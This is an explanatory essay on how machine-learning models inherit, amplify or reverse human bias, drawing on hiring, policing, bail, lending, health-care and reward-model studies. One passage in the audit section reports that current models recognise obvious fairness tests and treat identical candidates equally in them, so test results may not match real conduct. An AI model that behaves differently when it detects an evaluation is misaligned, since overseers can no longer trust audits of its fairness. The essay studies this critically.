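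Redaction works when it removes the only difference between the files. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes tests in Japanese in which language models scored women 0.139 points higher than men. The files differed only in the name, and hiding it removed 0.135 points of the gap. Real résumés contain other clues to ethnicity and gender. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026), researchers varied details that usually remain in Singaporean résumés after anonymisation. Models could infer ethnicity from languages alone, and hobbies and activities helped them infer gender. The models favoured résumés with markers of Chinese and Caucasian men.

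### Amazon's hiring tool

*Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, describes the best-known case of a model that penalised women without being given candidates' sex. The report relies on five anonymous sources familiar with the work. A team at Amazon had been building programs since 2014 to rate job candidates from one to five stars. The team built 500 models for different jobs and locations, and trained each to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés, which covered ten years and came mostly from men.

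By 2015 the company had realised that the system's ratings of candidates for software development and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The system marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It gave little weight to common programming skills and favoured verbs that appeared more often on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

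Amazon edited the programs to treat those terms neutrally, but could not rule out that they would discriminate in other ways. It had disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the tool often recommended unqualified people and gave almost random results. Amazon told Reuters that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that recruiters had looked at its recommendations.

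Dastin doesn't say what label Amazon's models learned to predict. His report therefore doesn't establish that they learned from historical hiring data that men were more likely to be hired, as Parasurama and Sedoc and many later writers say. If the label was whether Amazon hired the applicant, a male majority among the applicants would not by itself lead the models to penalize the word "women's". There would be no basis for the penalty if recruiters hired the same share of men and women with similar résumés. But if the models rated candidates by their resemblance to past résumés, a phrase that seldom appeared on those résumés could count against a woman even if every recruiter had been fair.

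### A penalty without a biased label

In an earlier draft, Isley and colleagues described their experiment as reproducing the problem reported at Amazon. The later version offers a rival explanation for the Amazon case, *omitted-variable bias*, in which a model uses group membership as a stand-in for relevant information it lacks.

Suppose recruiters give every applicant 10 points, plus 2 for having contributed to open-source software, and ignore gender. Among applicants, 60% of the men and 40% of the women have contributed, but the training data don't record this. The most accurate prediction is then 11.2 for a man and 10.8 for a woman. If the model recognises women by the word "women's", it will subtract 0.4 points for that word, although no recruiter penalised anyone for being a woman.

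For a linear model, the general result is

bias = Σ *s*ⱼ α*ⱼ*,

where *s*ⱼ is the average change in input *j* between the female and male versions of an application, and α*ⱼ* is the weight that the model gives to that input. The model is biased whenever the inputs that change with gender also help, on balance, to predict the label. This can happen with perfectly fair labels if something relevant is missing and the missing thing is correlated with gender.

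The master's applications may be a real example, with the direction reversed. The model trained on the undistorted scores favoured women by 0.67 points. Isley and colleagues suggest that the embeddings missed something, perhaps public service, that the admissions officers valued and that was more common among women. Mainly as a remedy for label bias, they had developed 396 specific measures of academic record, work history, essays and recommendations. When they added these measures, the model showed virtually no bias. They infer that the officers had not favoured women.

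A model that takes points off a woman's score for captaining a women's chess club treats her differently because of her sex, whether the cause is label bias or a missing variable. Either way, it would violate a rule against such treatment. But only label bias is inherited from people. If the cause is a missing variable, the recruiters may have followed their stated norm all along, and the company that built the model introduced the discrimination.

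### Evidence that would distinguish the two

One test is to give the model more of the relevant information, as the researchers did with the master's applications. In the invented example, adding open-source contributions would remove the penalty, because the model could add the 2 points for them directly. If recruiters had taken 0.4 points off every woman, the penalty would remain no matter how much information about their work the model had, as long as it could still identify them as women.

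The test isn't conclusive, because a penalty that remains might be due to another missing variable, and a penalty might disappear because the added information is itself biased. For instance, 39 of the 396 measures came from letters of recommendation. If the letter writers had described applicants of one gender more warmly than equally good applicants of the other, the measures would carry their bias into the model. The audit changed only explicit cues such as names and pronouns, so it would not detect this bias.

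A more direct test is to audit the people who made the decisions. Amazon could have given its recruiters old résumés with the gendered cues randomly swapped, making sure nobody saw one they had already judged. If the recruiters rated both versions equally, they were probably not the source of the penalty.

A third kind of evidence is how well men and women with the same model score later perform on the job. If the labels were fair and the model only lacked information, the two groups should perform about equally well, because the model's predictions, including its penalty, would be accurate on average. If the labels were biased against women, the women should perform better, since they needed stronger files to reach the same score. But an employer could compare only the people it had hired, who are a selected group, and in technical jobs few of them might be women.

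Dastin reports no test of these kinds. The penalties on "women's" and on the two colleges fit both explanations. The near-random recommendations suggest that the models lacked much of the information they needed, which makes a missing variable more plausible. But labels that were poor in other ways could also have led to near-random recommendations. Nobody has published an account of where Amazon's penalties came from that is comparable to Franglen's account of his rules at St George's.

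## When do biased past decisions not produce a biased model?

A model trained to predict an employer's decisions will copy any consistent bias in them. The employer can instead train a model on what happened after the decisions, such as whether the people it hired did the job well. That model may copy the bias, remove it, or favour the group the employer was biased against.

### One biased manager and three models

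Suppose that applicants from groups A and B have identical files. At interview, the manager learns each applicant's true chance of succeeding in the job, which is never recorded in the files. In both groups these chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so the groups are equally good. The manager hires applicants from A if their chance is above 50%, but applicants from B only if it is above 70%.

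The manager therefore hires 50% of the As and 30% of the Bs. The hired As have chances of success between 50% and 100%, so on average 75% of them succeed. The hired Bs have chances between 70% and 100%, so on average 85% of them succeed. A model given only the file and the group could learn from these records in three ways.

| Label | Training data | Prediction for A | Prediction for B | Group favoured |
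|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired | All applicants | 50% | 30% | A |
| Succeeded | Only those hired | 75% | 85% | B |
| Hired and succeeded, with everyone else counted as a failure | All applicants | 37.5% | 25.5% | A |

If *t* is the bar a group has to clear, the three predictions are 1 − *t*, (1 + *t*)/2 and (1 − *t*²)/2. Raising the bar for Bs lowers the first and third predictions for them and raises the second.

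The correct prediction of success is 50% for both groups. The model in the second row overestimates everyone because its training data exclude applicants rejected at the interview. It overestimates Bs more because the manager screened them more strictly. An employer who used this model to choose among new applicants would be unfair to As.

By the same arithmetic, an employer who tries to help a group can cause a model to disfavour it. If the manager lowered the bar for Bs to 30%, hired Bs would succeed 65% of the time and the second model would favour As.

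### Bias reversal

Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, prove a general version of this result, which they call *bias reversal*. Their main example is the police search. An officer sees a pedestrian's recorded features *X*, such as age and location, and other things *U* that nobody records, such as how the person behaved. Let *Y* be 1 if the person is carrying contraband, and let *R* be 1 for African Americans and 0 for white people. The officer makes a search when

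E[*Y* | *X*, *U*, *R*] ≥ *c* − τ*R*,

where *c* is the cost of a search and τ measures the officer's bias. A larger τ means that the officer will search African Americans on weaker suspicion.

The result depends on three assumptions. First, the labels are selective, so the records show whether someone had contraband only if an officer searched them. Second, the bias is a taste, which here means that the officer applies a different threshold to one group, whether from dislike or a fixed misperception. Third, the officer has useful information that the model lacks. Rambachan and Roth also assume that the records report search results accurately.

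Officers search people whose unrecorded behaviour looks suspicious, so a model trained on the results of searches will overestimate the risk of other pedestrians with the same recorded features. But the more biased officers are against African Americans, the less suspicious an African American has to look before officers search them, and the less the model overestimates the group's risk. If officers searched every African American, the model would no longer overestimate that group's risk, but it would still overestimate the risk of white people. Greater bias therefore leads to lower predicted risk for African Americans.

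When employers are more biased against a group, fewer of its members enter the hiring data, and those who do have passed a stricter selection. The model then overestimates the ability of the group's applicants by more, which helps them. But if the label is the hiring decision itself, or if the model's developers count everyone not selected as a zero, greater bias makes the predictions less favourable to the group.

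The theorem compares a model with the one that a less biased decision-maker's records would have produced, so it doesn't guarantee that the model will favour the disfavoured group overall. Suppose the manager learns less from interviews about Bs than about As, so that the estimates for Bs run only from 25% to 75%. With the bar for Bs still at 70%, hired Bs succeed 72.5% of the time, compared with 75% for hired As. The model trained on success now favours As, even though Bs faced the higher bar and the groups are equally good. Bias reversal still occurs, since lowering the bar for Bs to 50% would reduce their predicted success to 62.5%, but it is too weak to offset the difference in what the manager learns from interviews.

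Rambachan and Roth tested whether the effect holds in real data, using records from New York's stop-and-frisk programme for 2008 to 2013. They kept only pedestrians whom officers had searched and treated the officer's stated reason for the stop as information hidden from the model. To simulate officers with different degrees of bias, they ignored the results of some searches. As the simulated bias rose, a model trained on whether searches found contraband placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half of the population, while models trained on the other two labels placed more of them there. The researchers built in the kind of bias that their theory assumes, so the simulation can't show how officers' actual bias would affect a model.

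Removing race from the inputs can change the result. If the other features fully reveal a person's race, the model makes the same predictions as it would with race included. If they reveal it only partly, the model can either reverse the officers' bias or inherit it. Suppose that the additional African Americans searched because of the officers' bias have recorded features more typical of white people. Their low rate of contraband will then lower the predictions for white pedestrians more than those for other African Americans.

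### Bail in New York

A judge's bail decision depends on a prediction about the defendant, so bail is a natural setting for a model trained on outcomes. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) describes such a model, built from cases heard in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court, so the researchers first used failure to appear as the label. They call this outcome "crime" for convenience and report similar results for other outcomes, including re-arrest. The inputs covered the current offence and criminal history, but not race, ethnicity or gender.

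Selective labels make such a model harder to test as well as to train, because it may recommend releasing people whom the judges jailed, and there is no record of what those people would have done if released. The judges may also have had good reasons for jailing them that were not in the files.

Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this by using the near-random assignment of cases to judges, as Arnold and colleagues later did. Kleinberg's team started with the people whom the most lenient judges had released. They simulated jailing those the model rated riskiest until the release rate matched that of stricter judges, then compared the results. Because this only removed people from a group whose outcomes were known, the test didn't require guesses about anyone the judges had jailed. For the same increase in jailing, the model's choices prevented more failures to appear than the stricter judges'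 choices did.

They also simulated a policy in which the model ranked every defendant. The model could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These figures are less certain because the researchers had to estimate outcomes for jailed defendants from those of released defendants with similar files. The gains shrank but did not disappear under more pessimistic assumptions about the jailed defendants.

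Arnold and colleagues found that New York's judges had treated Black defendants worse than white defendants of the same risk. Yet when a model trained on cases those judges had selected jailed as many people as the judges had, the proportion of Black and Hispanic people among those jailed hardly changed. Requiring the model to jail a smaller share of these groups still preserved most of the reduction in crime.

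That doesn't make the model fair, because a jail population with an unchanged racial composition may still reflect the judges' discrimination. Estimates for New York bail show that a sophisticated algorithm can discriminate against Black defendants even when its training data doesn't include race.

### Screening résumés

An employer that wants to train a model on outcomes may have very few to use. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) studied 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and about 10% of interviews led to a hire. Of nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data, only 296 had job performance ratings. The researchers therefore trained a model to predict whether the company would hire an applicant it had interviewed.

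They then used the model to choose whom to interview from later applicants. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 9.4% of the people the recruiters had interviewed, but only 4.2% of those the model chose. Women's share rose from 34% to 41%. An estimated 32% of the model's choices would have been hired, compared with 10% of the recruiters'. No company acted on the model's choices, so the 32% estimate assumes that applicants the recruiters had turned down would have done as well as similar applicants who got interviews.

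Bias reversal requires recruiters to have useful information that the model lacks. These recruiters seem to have had none, so there was little reason to expect reversal here, even though recruiters elsewhere have discriminated against Black applicants. They never met the applicants and saw little beyond the details in the company's database. The company assigned applications to them at random, so Li and colleagues could compare strict recruiters with lenient ones. If recruiters had been good at spotting hidden quality, the people chosen by strict recruiters should have been more likely to get the job than those chosen by lenient ones, but they were not.

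That explains why there was no reversal, but not why the model chose so few Black and Hispanic applicants. The managers who made the final decisions may have been biased, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that hiring and offers depend on managers' discretion. The model also had few examples of successful Black and Hispanic applicants to learn from, since they made up 13% of applicants but under 5% of hires. Or these applicants may have met the company's criteria less often. The data do not separate these explanations.

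A second model used the same label but gave extra credit to applicants about whom it was uncertain:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty.

The uncertainty term is larger for people whose backgrounds are unusual in the training data. Of all the applicants this model chose, 24.3% were Black or Hispanic, and an estimated 27% would have been hired. A model could therefore do much better than the recruiters without the first model's preference for other groups.

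*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports a field experiment in which a company acted on a model's recommendations. The company trained the model on past applications for software engineering jobs. The label was 1 for applicants who had received an offer and 0 for all others, including those who had never had an interview. Rambachan and Roth show that this kind of label, the third in the table, will pass on bias.

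The model scored about 40,000 new applications and gave roughly 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer. The company randomly chose half of these 800 to get an interview automatically, and left the rest to its human screeners. Neither the interviewers nor the applicants knew about the experiment. Applicants whom the model approved but the screeners would have rejected passed their interviews 37% of the time. They were 14% more likely to pass than applicants whom both approved. According to Cowgill, the model also led the company to hire more women, members of racial minorities and graduates of less prestigious colleges.

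Cowgill's explanation is that the screeners were inconsistent. Suppose they repeatedly choose between two types of candidate. The type they dislike passes interviews 60% of the time, and the type they prefer passes 30%. If the screeners choose the disliked type in 40% of cases, perhaps because of mood or because some screeners are less biased, that type's average label is 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24. The other type's is 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18. The model will rank the disliked type higher and choose it every time. But if the screeners choose the disliked type in only 30% of cases, the averages are 0.18 and 0.21. The model will then always choose the weaker type and do worse than the screeners.

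A model can avoid the bias this way only if the disfavoured candidates are better than the favoured ones. If both types were equally likely to pass, the type that the screeners chose less often would always have the lower average label, so the model would always reject it. Inconsistent decisions can therefore help a model learn that a group is stronger than its rivals, but not that it is just as good. The experiment also doesn't establish that inconsistency caused the company's gains. Cowgill mentions supporting evidence in the introduction, but the section headed "Role of Noise" is empty in the March 2020 draft.

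Cowgill also shows why a penalty in a model doesn't show whom the model would harm. A model might score applicants lower for lack of experience and still help inexperienced applicants, if human screeners had penalised them more. For the same reason, the penalty on the word "women's" in Amazon's tool doesn't show whether women would have done better or worse under the tool than under the company's recruiters.

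### Approval or repayment

Lenders can train a model on loan officers' approvals or on borrowers' repayment. Suppose that applicants' risk of default is spread evenly from 0 to 20% in each racial group, and that loan officers judge it partly from conversations they don't record. They approve white applicants with a risk below 10% and Black applicants with a risk below 5%. A model trained on approvals will learn the officers' preference for white applicants, because they approve half of the white applicants and a quarter of the Black ones. But among approved borrowers, 5% of the white ones default and 2.5% of the Black ones do, so a model trained on repayment will favour Black applicants over white applicants with the same file.

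If officers decide only from information in the file, no hidden selection can cause a reversal. A model trained on repayment can then be accurate for the kinds of borrower that the lender has approved. But the lender has no record of whether Black applicants with a risk between 5% and 10% would have repaid. The model has to extrapolate from safer Black borrowers or from white borrowers with similar files, and its predictions may be wrong.

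A lender might fill the gap by treating rejected applicants as if they had defaulted, but that would bring the officers' bias back into the labels, as in the third row of the table. A lender can also affect who defaults. If it charges Black borrowers higher interest, some will default because of the higher payments, and a model trained on those defaults will predict higher risk for similar applicants.

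Rambachan and Roth name loans as a setting where their theorem applies, but they tested it only on police data. The amount of reversal in a real lender's records depends on how much its loan officers know that isn't in the files.

### When the recorded outcome is biased

Training on outcomes can fail badly when the outcome is a poor proxy for what people care about. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. The algorithm did not use race. It was trained to predict the cost of a patient's medical care, and it did so about equally well for Black and white patients.

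But cost was a biased measure of need. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' care cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients' care, partly because Black patients had less access to it. As a result, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, and had 26% more chronic illnesses at the cutoff for automatically qualifying for the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that if equally sick patients had the same chance of qualifying, Black patients would make up 46.5% of those who automatically qualified, up from 17.7%.

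The bias came from the wider health system, through a cost figure that looked objective, rather than from past decisions about who should join the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues confirmed that the label mattered by training models on different labels. When they trained a model to predict active chronic illnesses instead of cost, the proportion of Black patients in the highest-risk group almost doubled.

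Arrest records have the same weakness when used to measure crime. Suppose that 20% of people in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence, but police arrest half of the offenders in one and 30% in the other. The arrest rates will be 10% and 6%. A model trained on arrests will rate people in the first neighbourhood as riskier, and more data of the same kind will reduce the model's uncertainty without correcting the error. Failure to appear in court is less exposed to this problem, because a court can record a missed date wherever the defendant lives.

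At work, the recorded outcome is often someone's opinion. In the example of the biased manager, hired Bs succeeded 85% of the time and hired As 75%. Suppose supervisors judge who has succeeded and overlook some of the Bs' successes. If they overlook more than about 12% of them, the recorded rate for Bs falls below 75%, and a model trained on the ratings will favour As. Cowgill finds a similar limit in his model of hiring. Once the people who grade the disfavoured group are biased enough, no amount of inconsistency in the earlier selection will produce a less biased algorithm.

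When the supervisors' bias exactly offsets the manager's, the recorded success rate is 75% for both groups. The model will then treat As and Bs alike, even though it learned from a manager and supervisors who were all biased against Bs.

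## Do the people who rate AI answers pass on their biases?

A company that trains a model on supervisors' ratings can teach it the supervisors' biases. AI assistants carry a similar risk, because developers use people's ratings to teach a language model which answers are good. But the model learns from an enormous amount of human writing before anyone rates its answers, and the developer decides what the raters should reward. A bias in the finished assistant could therefore come from the raters, the writing or the developer's policy.

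### From ratings to an assistant

Developers begin with *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. This produces a *base model*. The developers then show raters, typically crowd workers, a prompt with two possible answers, and ask which answer is better. They use these choices to train a *reward model*, which gives every answer a score, *r*. Training adjusts the scores until

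P(A beats B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B))

fits the raters' choices as closely as possible. Here σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), which turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%.

Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores. They also penalise it for moving away from its starting behaviour, since it might otherwise drift into odd text that happens to score well. A weight, β, sets the strength of this penalty. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the exact solution to this trade-off. Written so that a larger β means a stronger pull toward the start, it is

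new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(*r*/β).

Suppose raters see two equally good answers, one in standard English and one in another dialect, and choose the standard one 60% of the time. The reward model will score the standard answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. If β is 0.1 and the language model was equally likely to give either answer before this training, the odds of the standard answer become e^(0.405/0.1), or about 58 to 1. The trained assistant then gives the standard answer about 98% of the time, although raters chose it only 60% of the time.

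The 60% could come from a slight bias in every rater, or from a fifth of the raters always choosing the standard answer while the rest chose at random. In the second case, most raters could truthfully say that they had no preference.

If the base model gave the two answers equally often, training with β = 1 would make the assistant give the standard answer 60% of the time, as the raters did. But if it already gave the standard answer 80% of the time, the same training would raise that to 86%, because the base model's initial imbalance adds to the raters' preference. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) analyses this distortion and uses the term *preference collapse* for the extreme case, in which the base model always gives the same answer and ratings cannot change the outcome.

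A difference in quality can outweigh the dialect preference. Suppose raters choose a more helpful answer over a less helpful one 70% of the time when both are in the same dialect, a gap of 0.847. If the more helpful answer is in the other dialect and the two effects add up, it still leads by 0.442, and with β = 0.1 the assistant would choose it about 99% of the time. But a language model can usually put the same helpful answer into standard English, and that version would score highest, so the other dialect would still almost disappear.

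### Dialect in ratings and reward models

Earlier work on toxic language showed how a model can learn people's reactions to a dialect. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that, in collections of tweets people had labelled for offensiveness, the labels correlated with features of African American English. Models trained on those labels were up to twice as likely to flag a tweet as offensive if it was in the dialect.

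Researchers have more recently applied such tests to reward models. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 of them on 1,843 prompts, each with one answer already marked as better and one as worse. They translated the prompts and answers into African American Language (the term they prefer), using rules that speakers had checked. After translation, all 17 models picked the better answer less often. The average drop was 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. In one example, a user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. In standard English, a reward model scored the refusal above an answer that revealed the PIN, but after translation it scored the refusal lower.

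This can happen even if raters are not prejudiced. Mire and colleagues suggest that the drop occurs partly because the data used to train reward models contains little of the dialect.

Their evidence on preference is closer to the worked example. When the prompt was in the dialect, all 17 reward models still scored the standard English version of an answer above the dialect version. But the translations were not entirely natural: speakers of the dialect rated one of the two sets of translation rules 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness, and one translated answer contains the word "uploat", which a reward model could penalise as a spelling mistake. In a separate test on 2,365 pairs of texts written or transcribed by people, mostly tweets, six reward models scored standard English higher, nine scored the dialect higher and two showed no significant difference. Those texts had no prompts and looked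 little like an assistant's answers, so this test isn't decisive either.

Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, changed the dialect of questions while keeping the answers the same, and found no consistent dialect penalty in ten reward models. Eight models gave significantly different scores, but the differences were small and their direction depended on the task. On average, answers to algorithm problems scored higher when the question was in standard English, and answers to planning problems scored higher when it was in African American Vernacular English. This is weak evidence about raters, who compare two answers to the same question, because their choices do not determine how a reward model's scores should compare across questions.

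It is also unclear whether people would reject a preference for standard English in an assistant's answers as a bias. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used the dialect lower than one that used standard English on qualities such as trustworthiness and suitability for its role. Some raters may think less of the dialect and its speakers, while others may only think that it sounds wrong coming from a machine, but their choices would look the same in the data.

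### Passing direct tests and failing indirect ones

Language models can also judge people by their dialect. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues showed models texts in African American English and in standard English, and asked about the writers without mentioning race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to suggest convicting them of crimes. When asked openly about Black people, newer models gave far more favourable answers. Hofmann and colleagues call prejudice against the dialect covert and openly expressed prejudice against Black people overt. They found that training on human feedback could widen the gap between the two.

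Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found a similar gap across many stereotypes. All eight models they tested had been trained on human feedback. One of them, GPT-4, did well on direct tests. When a question invited a stereotype but gave too little information to answer, it chose "not enough info" 98% of the time.

The researchers then gave the models lists of words and asked them to write one of two group labels after each word. If the labels are Julia and Ben, and the words concern weddings or the office, the score is

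bias = (share of Julia's words that concern weddings) + (share of Ben's words that concern the office) − 1.

A score of 1 means that the model paired every word according to the stereotype, and 0 means no association. In one test with the labels "black" and "white", GPT-4 paired "white" with all eight pleasant words and "black" with all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1. Across the eight models, Bai and colleagues found significant bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes.

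They also asked the models to divide roles between two people. GPT-4 tended to recommend a candidate with a white-sounding name for an executive job and one with a Black-sounding name for a secretarial job. It tended to give Ben a workshop on management and Julia one on weddings. Prompts that produced more stereotyped word lists also produced more stereotyped decisions, but GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so its word list may have influenced its decision. It was less biased when asked for a yes-or-no answer about one person at a time.

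The words "black" and "white" complicate the result because they are also colours, and the bias was smaller when the test used names of African origin. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Aligned but Blind*, using the base version of Meta's Llama 3 70B and a version that had been through *post-training*, which covers everything developers do after pretraining to shape a model's behaviour.

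| Test | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a negative stereotype when asked directly | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Linked "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons | 64.1% | 91.4% |

In the second row, 50% is neutral. When the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead of colour words, the post-trained model made the stereotyped link only 38.5% of the time. When the prompts clearly meant colours, the figure was 93.6%, about the same as in the ambiguous test. They conclude that post-training made the model less likely to interpret "black" as a race, so the ambiguous prompts did not trigger what it had learned about avoiding racial stereotypes. In a smaller Llama model, replacing the internal representation of the two words with one taken from a sentence about race reduced the stereotyped answers from 97.3% to 71.2%.

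This makes the word test less alarming as a measure of racial prejudice, since English habitually links the colour black with gloom. It doesn't explain the decisions about Julia and Ben. *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* (2024), a comment on an early version of the research by Bai and colleagues, offers a more general explanation. Post-training changes how a model responds to the kinds of prompt it covers, but the change may largely disappear for prompts that look different. If so, a model's rejecting a stereotype and then acting on it isn't evidence of concealment. The comment also points out that the size of the measured bias depends on which prompts, models and training runs researchers choose, and that there is no agreed standard for choosing them.

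Some newer models still show these biases. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* reports an average score of 0.38 on a medical version of the word test, with higher scores for larger models such as DeepSeek-Chat and ChatGPT-4o. Reasoning before answering reduces some of these biases, according to *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). Asking a model whether it could be wrong may also help. GPT-4 largely failed to notice the bias when Bai and colleagues asked it to check its own responses, but *Could you be wrong* (2025) describes ChatGPT pointing out the bias in its word associations after being asked that question.

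### Language models as recruiters

Name-swap audits of language models often find the opposite of the gaps that audits of employers find, which suggests that assistants don't simply copy the conduct of human employers. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested Claude 2.0, a model made by their own employer, Anthropic. They wrote 70 yes-or-no decisions, including job offers, loans and visas, and varied the person's age, race and gender to produce 9,450 questions. Claude was more likely to favour women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and less likely to favour people over 60. The racial effect was smaller when names were the only sign of race, and for Black-sounding names it was not statistically significant. Telling the model that discrimination is illegal, or asking it to think about how to avoid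 discrimination, greatly reduced the differences.

A larger audit found that the direction of bias changed between generations of models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real entry-level jobs, with only the name differing within each pair. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, chose candidates with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often, a gap in the same direction as Kline and colleagues had found at large American employers. The 13 models released later either showed no significant gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested on gender favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model from 2023, so the early pattern could be peculiar to it.

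In newer models the gaps may be close to zero. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency care to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned tests showed a significant difference by race after correction for the number of comparisons. In hiring, Black-sounding names scored 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, a difference that was not significant after the correction. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to that of any name.

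The study also tested whether context changes the result. Earlier research on charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some minority groups when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran did not find this reversal in hiring, lending or emergency care. However, the models could recognise a typical audit. When four applications were identical except for the names, the models ranked them as equal every time, and when asked what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. When the researchers disguised the comparison by varying the candidates' qualifications, only 2% of the answers described it that way. Equal treatment in an obvious audit is therefore weak evidence of how a model will rank real applicants, who seldom have identical qualifications.

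Other audits have found penalties for minority applicants. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews several. In one, models gave less favourable advice about people whose names suggested they were women or members of racial minorities. In another, hiring emails favoured white over Hispanic applicants, though the result depended on the wording of the prompt.

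A recruiter might use a model only to summarise applications. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) compared nearly a million résumé summaries written by four models. When the candidate's name changed, the facts stayed largely the same, but the evaluative language varied somewhat, mostly at the extremes. When another language model made simulated hiring decisions, this variation made the results less stable but did not consistently harm one group. An audit that measures only the average gap could miss the problem, because candidates who lose an interview over their name and others who gain one cancel out in the average.

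### Raters, text or policy

The audits do not show where these preferences came from. People who rate a chatbot's answers are mostly judging things other than job applicants, so any effect their ratings have on hiring must carry over from those judgments. A preference for women could come from raters who reward answers that seem considerate toward women, or from a developer's instructions or examples. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* hypothesizes that post-training first reproduced the bias in the pretraining text, then overcorrected, and later moved toward neutrality. The audit didn't test this, since its 14 models also differ in pretraining text, size and design.

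Comparing a base model with its post-trained version is a better test, because both learned from the same text. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, pretraining can account for the base model's 64.1%, but something in post-training raised the figure to 91.4%. Post-training combines human ratings with the developer's own examples and safety rules, so the comparison can't isolate the raters' effect. Bai and colleagues raise the possibility that raters' side-by-side comparisons amplify bias when models make comparative decisions.

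There is good evidence that pretraining contributes to bias. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2024), Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues had 77 models complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models wrote completions that favoured the group called "we" and disparaged others, but only some of the models with further training did.

Christian and colleagues showed that pretraining can also influence the reward model, which developers usually build from an existing language model. They trained reward models on the same human preferences, starting from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. When scoring answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Llama-based models gave higher scores to words about personal achievement and freedom, and the Gemma-based ones to words about love and relationships. The gap narrowed early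 in training and then stopped closing. Reducing it substantially took about 100,000 or more comparisons, and it was still wide in a pair of reward models that other researchers had trained with a different method on more than 630,000 comparisons. The experiment measured broad values, not bias about race or dialect, but it shows that a preference in a reward model doesn't have to come from its raters.

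To measure the raters' contribution, researchers would need to keep the starting model and the answers the same while changing the raters. They could show two groups of raters the same answers, train a reward model on each group's choices, and compare the results. They could also test the raters directly by randomly giving some of them an answer in standard English and others the same answer in another dialect. None of the studies of reward models and assistants described here did either. According to Mire and colleagues, most datasets come with little public information about who rated the answers. The claim that raters pass on their biases to assistants is plausible and follows from the mathematics, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that assistants have biases.

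### Choosing and instructing raters

If raters are a source of bias, a developer could choose different raters. In the worked example, a fifth of the raters always chose standard English. Halving that proportion would reduce the raters' combined preference for standard English from 60% to 55%, but the assistant would still use it 88% of the time. To reduce the assistant's use to 60%, the developer would have to cut the share of biased raters to about 2%. Removing the most biased raters may therefore do less than a developer expects, because training amplifies whatever preference is left.

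Recruiting raters who speak the dialect could help more if they prefer answers in it, because their choices would offset those of other raters. The chatbot study cited by Mire and colleagues suggests that many may not prefer such answers. They might still improve the ratings by understanding what a prompt in the dialect means and which answer handles it properly.

A developer can also give raters better instructions. When Sap and colleagues told raters that a tweet was probably written in African American English, the raters were significantly less likely to call it offensive. This suggests that some raters had misread the dialect. A similar instruction might work for AI answers, but it would have to specify what raters should reward. "Ignore dialect" and "prefer answers in the user's own dialect" would produce different assistants, and the developer would have to choose between them.

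Instructions are least likely to work on raters who don't notice their own reactions. A rater may try to ignore dialect and still find the answer in the standard dialect clearer or more intelligent. The developer could raise β to reduce the effect of this bias, but that would also weaken everything useful the raters had taught, such as refusing to reveal someone else's PIN. Some developers replace part of the human rating with judgments based on written principles.

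## Can a trained model show people their own discrimination?

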